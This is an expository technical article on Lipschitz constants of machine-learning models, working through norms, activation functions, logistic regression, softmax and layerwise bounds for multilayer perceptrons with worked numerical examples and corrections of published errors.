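# Lipschitz constants of logistic regression, multilayer perceptrons and convolutional networks

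## What a Lipschitz constant measures

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 5, two inputs that lie 0.1 apart anywhere in the input space have outputs at most 0.5 apart. In machine learning, the function is a trained model, the inputs are images or rows of measurements, and the constant measures the model's worst-case sensitivity. One can use it to prove that small changes to an input do not change a prediction, or to bound how much a model's error grows when the data change.

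Logistic regression, the simplest of the three models, multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the products and a fixed offset (the bias) to get a raw score, the logit $z$. The sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the logit into a probability.

A multilayer perceptron computes many such weighted sums in successive layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector. Between layers, the network applies a nonlinear activation function to each entry separately. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative entries with zero.

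A convolutional network has the same general structure, but most of its layers slide small filters across an image, using the same few weights at every position. A convolution is still a linear map, so one could write it as a very large matrix.

### Distances and norms

"Distance" needs a definition before the constant has one. Take a function $f$ with $d$ inputs and $m$ outputs, a norm $\|\cdot\|_\alpha$ for the inputs and a norm $\|\cdot\|_\beta$ for the outputs. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, let both norms be arbitrary and define

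$$L = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|_\beta}{\|x-y\|_\alpha}.$$

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest $L$ for which the distance between two outputs never exceeds $L$ times the distance between their inputs. A Lipschitz bound is a number proved to be at least as large as this constant. Papers often call a bound a "Lipschitz constant" when reporting results.

Three norms cover most of the work on neural networks. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm takes the largest absolute value. The choice matters even for a function as plain as $f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1-4x_2$. Let the input move by 0.1:

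- In $\ell_2$, the worst step points along $(3,-4)$ and changes the output by 0.5, so the constant is 5.
- In $\ell_\infty$, both coordinates may move by 0.1 at once, one up and one down. The output changes by 0.7 and the constant is 7.
- In $\ell_1$, the two coordinates share a budget of 0.1. The worst case spends all of it on $x_2$, which changes the output by 0.4, so the constant is 4.

Each of these numbers is the dual norm of the weight vector $(3,-4)$, where the dual of the input norm $\|\cdot\|$ is defined by $\|w\|_* = \sup_{\|v\|\le 1} w^\top v$. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are dual to each other.

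With several outputs, the weights form a matrix $W$, and the operator norm $\sup_{v\neq 0}\|Wv\|_\beta/\|v\|_\alpha$ replaces the dual norm. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) gives convenient formulas for cases where inputs and outputs are measured in the same norm: the largest column sum of absolute values for $\ell_1$, the largest row sum of absolute values for $\ell_\infty$, and the largest singular value, or spectral norm, for $\ell_2$. Adding a second output, $5x_2$, to the example gives a matrix with rows $(3,-4)$ and $(0,5)$, whose constants are 9 in $\ell_1$, 7 in $\ell_\infty$ and $\sqrt{45}\approx 6.71$ in $\ell_2$. The $\ell_1$ constant, which was the smallest of the three with one output, is now the largest, so a constant means very little unless its norms are stated.

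Multiplying a Lipschitz constant for $\ell_2$ inputs by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input entries, gives a bound for $\ell_\infty$ inputs, because the $\ell_2$ norm of a vector is at most $\sqrt d$ times its largest absolute entry. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the factor is 28.

### The steepest slope

A linear function stretches distances in the same way at every input, so its Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of its matrix. When a function is curved, its slopes vary with the input $x$ and are given by the Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix of partial derivatives at $x$. The Lipschitz constant is then the supremum of the Jacobian's operator norm over all inputs.

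The argument runs in two directions. Very close to $x$ the function behaves like its linear approximation, so two nearby inputs in the worst direction separate by about $\|J(x)\|$ times their distance, and the constant cannot be smaller than that. Nor can it exceed the supremum. Walk from $x$ to $y$ in a straight line and add up the movement of the output:

$$f(y)-f(x)=\int_0^1 J\big(x+t(y-x)\big)\,(y-x)\,dt.$$

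At every moment the output moves at most $\sup\|J\|$ times as fast as the input, so the total displacement is at most $\sup\|J\|\cdot\|y-x\|$.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a July 2026 review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, requires a convex domain for the Lipschitz constant to equal the largest slope, because the straight path between any two points has to stay inside the domain. For example, a function defined only on two intervals, equal to 0 from 0 to 1 and equal to 1 from 2 to 3, has slope zero everywhere it is defined, but its Lipschitz constant is 1.

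ReLU has a kink at zero, so a ReLU network has no Jacobian at some inputs, but this is harmless. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) relies on Rademacher's theorem, which states that a Lipschitz function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of zero volume. In a ReLU network, the kinks divide the input space into finitely many polyhedra, and on each one the network is an affine map $T_i x + t_i$. Along a straight line from $x$ to $y$, the output moves within each polyhedron by at most $\|T_i\|$ times the length of the segment inside it. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest of the norms $\|T_i\|$, which *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) proves for every continuous piecewise linear network.

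At a kink, one can still define a generalized Jacobian, the set of all weighted averages of the Jacobians just around it. Because a norm is convex, no average can have a larger norm than the Jacobian with the largest norm among those averaged. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) ignores the non-differentiable points for this reason.

Software can still compute the wrong slope at points where ReLU has no derivative. PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function, whose slope is 1 everywhere, as $2x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at $x=0$. They also prove that the weight settings for which a network can have this error form a set of measure zero.

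### Combining constants

Since a network chains simple functions together, it helps to know what chaining does to the constant. If $f$ comes first and $g$ second, applying the definition twice gives

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(y))\| \le L(g)\,\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L(g)\,L(f)\,\|x-y\|,$$

so the constants multiply, as long as the norm on $f$'s outputs is also the norm on $g$'s inputs. For a sum $f+g$ of two functions, the triangle inequality gives the bound $L(f)+L(g)$. A residual block, which adds its input back to its output as $x+\varphi(x)$, therefore has a constant of at most $1+L(\varphi)$. And if one stacks the outputs of $f$ and $g$ into a longer vector and uses the same $\ell_p$ norm at both ends, then $L^p \le L(f)^p+L(g)^p$. For $\ell_\infty$ the constant is simply the larger of the two.

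These rules give upper bounds, which can be much larger than the true constant. The functions $x$ and $-x$ each have constant 1, so the bound for their sum is 2, but the sum is zero and has constant 0. The outputs $3x_1-4x_2$ and $5x_2$ each have Euclidean constant 5, so the bound for the stacked outputs is $\sqrt{50}\approx 7.07$, while the true constant is about 6.71.

The composition rule matters most for networks, but the bound it gives can be loose, as the absolute value shows. A network with two hidden units computes it as $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The first layer has weights $(1,-1)$ and the second has weights $(1,1)$. Each has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. The slope of $|x|$ is either $-1$ or $1$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The product is larger because it counts both hidden units, which are never active together. Splittgerber trained 20 ReLU networks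 on data from the absolute value function and found an average Lipschitz constant of 1.15 and an average product of 3.12.

### Global and local constants

The supremum in the definition can be taken over all possible inputs, which gives the global constant, or only over pairs of points in a stated region, which gives a local one. A local constant applies only when both points lie in the region. It is never larger than the global constant, because a smaller region contains fewer pairs to compare. Splittgerber measured the effect on a small network with 11 inputs, trained on wine-quality data. Its global Euclidean constant is 4.23. When every input is confined to the range from $-0.1$ to $0.1$, the constant is 3.32. It rises to 3.61 when the range doubles and to 4.12 when it doubles again, and it equals the global value when the range is $-1$ to $1$. The constant for the smallest range took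 five seconds to compute, compared with six minutes for the global constant.

The region is usually a neighbourhood of one input, such as the Euclidean ball used in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025). The term "local Lipschitz constant" is not always used in the same way. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) fixes one of the two points at the centre and varies only the other, which can give a smaller number. For ReLU on the interval from $-2$ to $1$, the largest ratio with one point fixed at $-1$ is 1/2, while the constant over all pairs in the interval is 1. "Locally Lipschitz continuous" is an older mathematical term for a function that has a finite constant in some neighbourhood of every point. The function $x^2$ is locally Lipschitz continuous, with constant 2 between $-1$ and $1$, but it has no finite global constant.

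### Upper and lower bounds

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so in practice one usually works with an upper or lower bound. Lower bounds are easy to compute. The distance between the outputs for any two distinct inputs, divided by the distance between those inputs, is a lower bound, and so is the Jacobian's norm at any input where the network is differentiable. Sampling many inputs and keeping the largest norm still gives only a lower bound, because the network may be steeper at an input that wasn't sampled.

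It is hard to predict how far an estimate from sampled points will fall below the true Lipschitz constant. Splittgerber evaluated Jacobians on a grid of five million points. This gave 1.677 for one wine-quality network, close to the exact 1.74, but 1.629 for another whose exact constant was 4.23. Jordan and Dimakis used random test points instead. On average, the largest gradient they found was 42% below the true constant for small networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and 33% below it on synthetic data.

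Some methods extrapolate from the samples to estimate the true maximum. CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, does this with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. In Jordan and Dimakis's comparison, its estimate was 37% too low on the digits and 28% too high on the synthetic data, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Goodfellow (2018) objects in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample is a staircase with a short, steep ramp in place of each jump. If the ramps take up a millionth of the width, their slope is a million, but a thousand random samples will miss every ramp about 999 times out of 1,000 and give a slope of zero.

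A guarantee remains valid if the Lipschitz constant is overestimated, but it can fail if the constant is underestimated. Suppose a model's score is 2 above the threshold at which its prediction flips, and the true constant is 10. Then no change to the input smaller than 0.2 can flip the prediction. If the largest gradient found by sampling is 4, the calculated safe distance is 0.5, but an input only 0.3 away might flip the prediction. A proved upper bound of 25 gives a safe distance of 0.08, which is smaller than necessary but correct.

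### Activation functions

An activation acts on each entry separately, so its Lipschitz constant in any $\ell_p$ norm is the steepest slope of a function of one variable. The table gives exact or rounded values. Luo and colleagues list all of them except Mish, whose value comes from *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026).

| Activation | Formula | Lipschitz constant | Where it is steepest |
|---|---|---|---|
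| ReLU | $\max(0,x)$ | 1 | $x>0$ |
| Leaky ReLU | $\max(\alpha x,x)$, usually $0<\alpha<1$ | $\max(1,\alpha)$ | $x>0$ if $\alpha<1$ |
| ELU | $x$ if $x>0$, else $\alpha(e^x-1)$ | $\max(1,\alpha)$ | $x>0$ if $\alpha<1$ |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-x})$ | 1/4 | $x=0$ |
| Tanh | $\tanh x$ | 1 | $x=0$ |
| Softplus | $\log(1+e^x)$ | 1 | approached as $x\to\infty$ |
| SiLU (Swish) | $x/(1+e^{-x})$ | 1.0998 | $x\approx 2.40$ |
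| Mish | $x\tanh(\log(1+e^x))$ | 1.089 | $x\approx 1.5$ |
| GELU | $x\,\Phi(x)$, with $\Phi$ the normal distribution function | 1.1289 | $x=\sqrt2$ |

Softmax turns a vector of logits into probabilities. Each probability depends on every logit, so softmax's Lipschitz constant has to be derived separately. It is 1/2 in the Euclidean norm.

The sigmoid's entry, $\tfrac14$, contradicts some well-known papers. The sigmoid's slope is $\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$. The two factors are positive and add up to 1, so their product is largest when both equal $\tfrac12$, which gives $\tfrac14$. Scaman and Virmaux list the sigmoid among the activations with constant 1. *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks* (2020) gives the correct value, and Luo and colleagues explicitly correct the error with a proof and a numerical check. *LDLT $\mathcal{L}$-Lipschitz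 Network* (2025) gives GELU's constant correctly to nine decimals but still lists the sigmoid's as 1.

Since 1 is a valid upper bound for the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant, every guarantee that uses it still holds, but is weaker than it could be by a factor of 4 per sigmoid layer, or 64 after three layers. Underestimating an activation's constant is worse, because the calculated bound may then fall below the network's true constant. Gouk and colleagues wrote in 2018 that most common activations are at worst 1-Lipschitz, but GELU, SiLU and Mish have larger constants. Ten GELU layers can contribute a factor of up to $1.1289^{10}\approx 3.4$, which a calculation that assumes a constant of 1 leaves out.

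## Logistic regression: an exact formula

Logistic regression is a linear function followed by a sigmoid, $h(x)=\sigma(w^\top x+b)$. For this pair, multiplying the constants gives the exact answer, because a linear function is equally steep everywhere. The logits of two inputs $x$ and $x'$ differ by $w^\top(x-x')$, which is at most $\|w\|_*\|x-x'\|$ by the definition of the dual norm. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so

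$$|h(x)-h(x')|\le \tfrac14\,|w^\top(x-x')|\le \frac{\|w\|_*}{4}\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The constant $\|w\|_*/4$ is the smallest that works. The gradient of $h$ is $p(1-p)\,w$, where $p=h(x)$ is the predicted probability. At any input whose logit is zero, $p=\tfrac12$ and the gradient is $w/4$, so the slope in the steepest direction is exactly $\|w\|_*/4$. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove the upper bound for every $\ell_p$ norm but claim equality only for the Euclidean norm. The gradient at a zero logit gives equality for every $\ell_p$ norm. The bias $b$ does not affect the constant because it only shifts where the model is steepest.

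### A worked example

Take $w=(3,4)$ and $b=0$. The constant is $5/4=1.25$ for Euclidean input changes and $7/4=1.75$ for $\ell_\infty$ changes. Now place two inputs 0.1 apart, on opposite sides of the line where the logit is zero:

- In $\ell_2$, go from $(-0.03,-0.04)$ to $(0.03,0.04)$. The logit rises from $-0.25$ to $0.25$ and the probability from 0.438 to 0.562. The change is 0.1244, and the constant allows 0.125.
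- In $\ell_\infty$, go from $(-0.05,-0.05)$ to $(0.05,0.05)$. The logit rises from $-0.35$ to $0.35$ and the probability by 0.1732. The constant allows 0.175.

Both changes are slightly below the limit because the sigmoid flattens on either side of zero. The gap vanishes as the two inputs approach each other.

Far from that line, the constant greatly overestimates the slope. At $x=(0.6,0.8)$ the logit is 5, the probability is 0.993 and the Euclidean slope is only 0.033, about 38 times smaller than 1.25. The constant is also useless for large changes in the input. For two inputs at distance 2, it gives an upper bound of 2.5 on the change in probability, which can never exceed 1 anyway.

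The Lipschitz constant also depends on the units of the inputs. Converting a length from metres to centimetres multiplies that input by 100. Dividing its weight by 100 keeps every prediction the same but changes $\|w\|$. The constants of two models are therefore comparable only if both models use the same feature scaling.

### Five constants with one name

"The Lipschitz constant of logistic regression" can mean any of five numbers, depending on the function and the variable. The function can be the logit, the probability, the loss or the loss's gradient. The variable can be the weights, which vary during training while the data stay fixed, or the input, which varies once the model is trained and the weights are fixed. The usual loss is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yz})$ for a logit $z$ and a label $y$ of $1$ or $-1$, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives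 to the correct label.

| What varies | What one measures | Lipschitz constant | Euclidean value for $w=(3,4)$, $x=(5,12)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Logit | $\Vert w\Vert_*$ | 5 |
| Input | Probability | $\Vert w\Vert_*/4$ | 1.25 |
| Input | Logistic loss | $\Vert w\Vert_*$ | 5 |
| Weights | Logistic loss on one example $x$ | $\Vert x\Vert_*$ | 13 |
| Weights | Gradient of that loss | $\Vert x\Vert_2^2/4$ | 42.25 |

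The slope of the logistic loss with respect to the logit is $-y/(1+e^{yz})$. Its size is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, so it stays below 1 and approaches 1 when the model is confidently wrong. Sutherland (2025) uses this in the course notes *Infinite H with Covering Numbers* to show that the loss is 1-Lipschitz in the logit. Since the logit is $w^\top x+b$, the loss has Lipschitz constant $\|w\|_*$ in $x$ and $\|x\|_*$ in $w$, neither of which contains the factor 1/4.

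The Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights is $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$, whose largest eigenvalue is $p(1-p)\|x\|_2^2$. This eigenvalue is at most $\|x\|_2^2/4$, and with $b=0$ it reaches that value at $w=0$, so the gradient has Lipschitz constant $\|x\|_2^2/4$. If training also adjusts the bias, appending a 1 to $x$ accounts for it and adds 1 to $\|x\|_2^2$.

**Input-side constants.** Whether a small input change can flip the predicted class depends on the logit, whose Lipschitz constant is $\|w\|_*$, because the distance to the decision boundary is the absolute value of the logit divided by $\|w\|_*$. For a reader who uses the probability itself, for example as a risk score, the right constant is $\|w\|_*/4$. That constant also applies to Chen and Xia's experiments, which score a model by the absolute difference between label and output. The logistic loss has constant $\|w\|_*$, which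 is why the norm of $w$ can serve as a regularizer against shifted inputs.

**The loss in the weights.** Generalization bounds, which limit how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data, use $\|x\|$. Sutherland considers every weight vector of norm up to $B$ and inputs of norm up to $C$. Since there are infinitely many such vectors, the proof picks a finite set of them that comes close to all the others and applies a standard probability inequality to each. The Lipschitz constant then limits how much the loss can differ between any weight vector and its nearest neighbour in the set. With $m$ training examples and $d$ features, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most

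$$\frac{BC}{\sqrt{2m}}\left(1+\sqrt{\log\tfrac1\delta+\tfrac d2\log(72m)}\right)$$

for all these weight vectors at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $B=5$, $C=1$, two features, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 0.18.

The same constant appears in guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from a few examples at a time. In the setting of *Clipping the Price of Adaptivity at the Tail* (Kreisler, Carmon and Hinder, 2026), the gap to the lowest achievable loss after $T$ steps is of order $LD/\sqrt T$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant in the weights and $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. For logistic regression, $L$ is the largest $\|x\|_2$ in the data.

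In differentially private training, $\|x\|$ affects how much noise is added. To limit what a model reveals about any one person, the algorithm shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, the clip norm, and adds noise in proportion to that maximum. A clip norm equal to the largest per-example Lipschitz constant leaves every gradient intact but requires more noise than a smaller one would. In *Beyond Uniform Lipschitz Condition in Differentially Private Optimization*, Das, Kale and colleagues (2022) recommend a clip norm no larger than the smallest per-example constant. At the same level of privacy, this improved test accuracy by nearly 9% on the image dataset CIFAR-100 and by 6.5% on the handwritten-character dataset EMNIST. They also point out that when inputs can be arbitrarily large, as with Gaussian data, no single constant covers every example.

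**The gradient in the weights.** The safe step size for gradient descent depends on how quickly the gradient changes. If the gradient has Lipschitz constant $L$, a step size of $1/L$ never increases the loss. For the example $x=(5,12)$, this step size is $1/42.25\approx0.024$. For the average loss over $n$ examples, the constant is the largest eigenvalue of $\frac{1}{4n}\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, which can be well below the constants for individual examples. The inputs $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ each have constant 1, but their average loss has constant 1/2, so the step size can be twice as large.

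*A Stochastic Gradient Method with an Exponential Convergence Rate for Finite Training Sets* (Le Roux, Schmidt and Bach, 2012) treats sums of functions whose gradients are Lipschitz. Its method stores earlier gradients, which lets the error shrink geometrically when the sum is strongly convex. For logistic regression, the constant to use for the step size is $\|x\|_2^2/4$. Chen and Xia cite this paper for the Lipschitz constant of logistic regression, but they need $\|w\|_*/4$, which they derive in an appendix. In the example above, using the step-size constant instead would give 42.25 rather than the correct 1.25.

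### Softmax

With more than two classes, the model has one weight vector $w_i$ per class, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix $W$. The logits are $z=Wx+b$, and softmax turns them into probabilities $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Many papers took softmax's Euclidean Lipschitz constant to be 1, and one gave 1/4. Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the constant is 1/2 in every $\ell_q$ norm with $q\ge1$.

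The proof starts from the Jacobian, $J=\mathrm{Diag}(p)-pp^\top$. It has $p_i(1-p_i)$ on the diagonal and $-p_ip_j$ elsewhere, so the absolute values in row $i$ add up to

$$p_i(1-p_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}p_ip_j=2p_i(1-p_i)\le\tfrac12.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ operator norm is the largest such row sum. The matrix is symmetric, so its column sums are the same and its $\ell_1$ operator norm is also at most 1/2.

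An interpolation inequality covers the norms in between. For any square matrix $A$,

$$\|A\|_q\le\|A\|_1^{1/q}\,\|A\|_\infty^{1-1/q}.$$

To see why, apply Hölder's inequality to one row of $Av$:

$$\Big(\sum_j|A_{ij}||v_j|\Big)^q\le\Big(\sum_j|A_{ij}|\Big)^{q-1}\sum_j|A_{ij}||v_j|^q.$$

The first factor on the right is at most $\|A\|_\infty^{q-1}$. Summing over the rows multiplies each $|v_j|^q$ by a column sum, which is at most $\|A\|_1$. Taking the $q$-th root then gives the inequality. Substituting 1/2 for both $\|A\|_1$ and $\|A\|_\infty$ gives a bound of 1/2 for every $q$.

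The constant 1/2 is the smallest possible. In $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, the slope reaches 1/2 whenever one class has probability exactly 1/2, as with the $n$ logits $(\ln(n-1),0,\dots,0)$. In the other norms, if there are more than two classes, reaching 1/2 would require the probabilities $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0,\dots,0)$, and softmax never outputs an exact zero. The slope can still get arbitrarily close to 1/2. For example, the logits $(0,0,-5)$ give the probabilities 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003. If the first logit rises slightly and the second falls by the same amount, their probabilities change at 0.498 times that rate and the third stays constant, so the ratio is 0.498 in every norm. Lowering the third logit further brings the ratio closer to 1/2.

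A Lipschitz constant of 1/4 is too small even with two classes. The first probability is then the sigmoid of $z_1-z_2$, whose maximum slope is 1/4. But when one logit rises by $t$ and the other falls by $t$, their difference changes by $2t$, so the probability can change at a rate of up to 1/2 with respect to $t$.

Nair also perturbed the inputs of softmax in trained models. On one set of prompts, the largest ratios of output change to input change were 0.4999 in the language model GPT-2 and 0.4995 in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, so real models get close to the limit of $1/2$. Multiplying the logits by $\lambda$ before softmax changes the constant to $\lambda/2$.

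### Several classes

Chaining softmax with the linear layer gives the Euclidean bound $\|W\|_2/2$, half the spectral norm of $W$. Chen and Xia found sharper formulas. Let $D(W)=\max_{i,j}\|w_i-w_j\|_2$ be the largest distance between two rows of $W$. For Euclidean input changes, the constant of $\mathrm{softmax}(Wx+b)$ is

$$\frac{D(W)}{2\sqrt2}\ \text{ for } \ell_2 \text{ outputs}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{D(W)}{2}\ \text{ for } \ell_1 \text{ outputs}.$$

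We can derive them by moving the input at unit speed in a direction $u$. The logits then change at the rates $v=Wu$, and the probability of class $i$ changes at the rate $a_i=p_i(v_i-\bar v)$, where $\bar v=\sum_jp_jv_j$ is the average rate. The sum of the $|a_i|$ is the mean absolute deviation of $v$ from $\bar v$. It is at most the standard deviation, which is at most half the range of $v$. The range equals $(w_i-w_j)^\top u$ for some pair of classes, so it is at most $D(W)$. The sum is therefore at most $D(W)/2$, which is the $\ell_1$ bound.

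The $\ell_2$ bound follows from the $\ell_1$ bound. Probabilities sum to 1, so the rates $a_i$ sum to 0. The positive rates therefore sum to some $S\le D(W)/4$ and the negative ones to $-S$, so the sum of squares is at most $2S^2\le D(W)^2/8$. Chen and Xia instead assert, without proof, that classes with intermediate rates cannot raise the maximum. Using the $\ell_1$ bound avoids that step. The $\ell_1$ bound also shows that no single class's probability can change faster than $D(W)/4$.

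These formulas are upper bounds for every $W$, but they are not always exact, contrary to what Chen and Xia state. They are exact only if there are inputs for which the two classes with the most distant weight vectors each have probability close to 1/2. With one feature, no biases and three classes with weights $-1$, 0 and 1, $D(W)=2$ and the $\ell_1$ formula gives 1. However, the outer classes are equally likely only at $x=0$, where the middle class also has probability 1/3, and the steepest slope anywhere is about 0.70. The formulas are exact if the weight vectors are affinely independent, meaning that the differences $w_i-w_1$ are linearly independent, because the differences between logits can then take any values. This is usually the case when there are more features than classes, as in Chen and Xia's image classifier with 2,048 features.

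With two classes, the formulas must agree with the sigmoid. The first probability is $\sigma(w^\top x+b_1-b_2)$ with $w=w_1-w_2$, so $D(W)=\|w\|_2$ and the first probability has Lipschitz constant $\|w\|_2/4$. The second probability changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the change in the probability vector is $\sqrt2$ times as large in Euclidean length and twice as large in $\ell_1$ length. The corresponding constants are $\|w\|_2/(2\sqrt2)$ and $\|w\|_2/2$. For $w=(3,4)$, the three constants are 1.25, 1.77 and 2.5.

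The spectral-norm bound is never smaller than the exact Euclidean constant, since $w_i-w_j=W^\top(e_i-e_j)$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and therefore $D(W)\le\sqrt2\,\|W\|_2$. How much larger it is depends on how one writes the same model:

| Rows of $W$ | $D(W)/(2\sqrt2)$ | $\Vert W\Vert_2/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1.5,2)$ and $(-1.5,-2)$ | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| $(3,4)$ and $(0,0)$ | 1.77 | 2.5 |
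| $(33,44)$ and $(30,40)$ | 1.77 | 37.2 |

All three matrices give identical probabilities, because adding the same vector to every row shifts all the logits equally, which doesn't change the softmax output. The added vector can still increase the spectral norm. Subtracting the average row from every row before computing the norm removes this effect.

For several classes, the loss is the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Its gradient in the input is $\sum_jp_j(w_j-w_y)$, a weighted average of differences between rows, so its norm is at most the distance from $w_y$ to the farthest row. The norm approaches this bound as the probability of the farthest class approaches 1, so the bound is the loss's Lipschitz constant for label $y$. The maximum over all labels is $D(W)$.

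Das and colleagues show that the norm of the gradient in the weights is at most $\sqrt2\,\|x\|_2$. The factor $\sqrt2$ is the greatest possible distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, and it is also the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of cross-entropy in the logits. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, use a constant of this kind to bound how much compression changes the loss. Replacing $W$ with a simpler matrix changes the loss by at most the product of the loss's Lipschitz constant in the logits, the largest input norm, and the Euclidean length of the change in the weights. The Lipschitz constant of the gradient in the weights is $\|x\|_2^2/2$, with softmax's 1/2 in place of the sigmoid's 1/4.

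### Bounding the loss as one function

It is tempting to get the loss's constant by multiplying the constant of cross-entropy, as a function of the probability, by the constant of the model. The slope of $-\log p$ is $-1/p$, which has no limit as $p$ approaches zero. Chen and Xia therefore assume that the outputs lie between $a$ and $1-a$, where cross-entropy has the constant $1/a$. With probabilities clipped to the range from 0.01 to 0.99, that is 100. Chaining then gives

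$$100\cdot\frac{\|w\|_*}{4}=25\,\|w\|_*,$$

whereas the logistic loss taken as one function has the constant $\|w\|_*$. For $w=(3,4)$ and Euclidean changes, this is 125 against 5.

The factor of 25 arises because the two functions are steep in different places. At $p=0.01$ cross-entropy has slope 100, but the sigmoid's slope is only $0.01\cdot0.99=0.0099$. At $p=0.5$ the sigmoid is at its steepest, 1/4, but the slope of cross-entropy has fallen to 2. For any $p$ the product is

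$$\frac1p\cdot p(1-p)=1-p,$$

which is never more than 1, and at most 0.99 with the clipping. A looser clip makes chaining worse: at $a=10^{-6}$ it gives $250{,}000\,\|w\|_*$, and the true constant still doesn't exceed $\|w\|_*$. With several classes the ratio is the same, since the probability of the correct class has a constant of at most $D(W)/4$ and the loss has $D(W)$.

Chaining gives tighter bounds for other losses. For the squared error $(1-p)^2$ on an example with label 1, it gives $2\cdot\tfrac14\|w\|_*=0.5\,\|w\|_*$. The slope with respect to the logit is $2p(1-p)^2$, which peaks at $p=\tfrac13$, so the exact constant is $\tfrac{8}{27}\|w\|_*\approx0.30\,\|w\|_*$. For the absolute error $|y-p|$, chaining gives the exact constant because the slope in $p$ has size 1 everywhere.

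Clipping is still useful if the labels can change too. Chen and Xia allow labels anywhere between 0 and 1, and cross-entropy then changes with the label at a rate equal to the absolute value of the logit. This rate is unbounded without clipping, but it is at most $\log 99\approx4.6$ when probabilities are clipped to between 0.01 and 0.99.

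## A multilayer perceptron bounded layer by layer

A perceptron with $K$ linear layers computes

$$f(x)=M_K\,\rho\big(\cdots\rho(M_2\,\rho(M_1x+b_1)+b_2)\cdots\big)+b_K,$$

where $M_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and biases of layer $k$, and $\rho$ applies the activation function to each entry. Logistic regression has an exact formula because a single linear map comes before its sigmoid. With several layers, the slope depends on which hidden units are active at a given input. The simplest way around this is to bound each layer separately and multiply.

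In the Euclidean norm, the constant of each linear layer is the spectral norm of its matrix, and ReLU has constant 1. By the composition rule, a ReLU network therefore satisfies the product bound

$$L(f)\le\|M_K\|_2\cdots\|M_2\|_2\,\|M_1\|_2.$$

The bound goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which first showed that imperceptible changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the layers' norms to find out whether the layers could amplify such changes. A small product rules out these misclassifications, but they point out that a large product doesn't prove that they occur. They also suggested penalizing the norms during training.

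Scaman and Virmaux extended the idea from perceptrons to any function that automatic differentiation can handle. Automatic differentiation breaks a function into elementary operations and applies the chain rule to them. Their algorithm, AutoLip, goes through these operations in order. For each one, it multiplies the Lipschitz bound of every input by the largest possible partial derivative with respect to that input, then adds the results. For $\ln(1+e^{x/2})+|x/2-\omega\sin x|$ with $\omega\ge0$, the two terms contribute $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12+\omega$, and their sum, $1+\omega$, is the exact constant. For a perceptron whose activations have Lipschitz constant 1, AutoLip gives the product bound.

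### Computing the spectral norms

The spectral norm of a matrix $M$ is usually estimated by power iteration. The method starts with a random unit vector $v$, then repeatedly replaces it with $M^\top Mv$ and rescales it to length 1. Multiplying by $M^\top M$ scales the component of $v$ along each singular direction by the square of its singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates. The estimate of the norm is then $\|Mv\|_2$.

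For a convolution, the matrix $M$ can be too large to write down. Scaman and Virmaux avoid it with the identity

$$M^\top Mv=\nabla g(v),\qquad g(v)=\tfrac12\|f(v)-f(0)\|_2^2,$$

for a layer $f(x)=Mx+b$. Subtracting $f(0)$ removes the bias, and PyTorch can compute the gradient without ever forming $M$.

Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, since $\|Mv\|_2\le\|M\|_2$ for every unit vector $v$. If the estimates for ten layers are each 1% too low, their product is almost 10% too low and may be smaller than the network's true Lipschitz constant. A proof that uses the product as an upper bound could then be invalid.

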